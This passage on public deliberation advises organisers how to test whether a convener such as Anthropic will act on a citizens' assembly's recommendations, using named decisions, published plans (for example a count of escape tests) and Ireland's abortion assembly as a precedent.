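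Before the first meeting, organisers can test whether a convener is likely to act on the result by asking it to name a decision that is still open, who will make it and when. For example, Anthropic could say that its board will decide on 1 June whether to train a model beyond the next limit, and that it will read the members' report first. If it could name only its general approach to safety, members would have no specific decision to influence. The organisers should also ask who will write the reply. The communications department would probably only thank the members, but the engineers and lawyers who would have to carry out a recommendation can say what it would cost and when it could start.

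A consultation can still matter when some of its proposals are rejected. Ireland's parliament narrowed what its assembly proposed on abortion, and few people think it ignored the members. The convener should be able to point to at least one thing it did differently because of the assembly, and the easiest way to check is to have it publish its plans before the members vote. If Anthropic published a plan to run 6,000 escape tests, then ran 10,000 because the members asked for that many, anyone could see the change. Without a published plan, the company could credit the assembly for a number it had already chosen.
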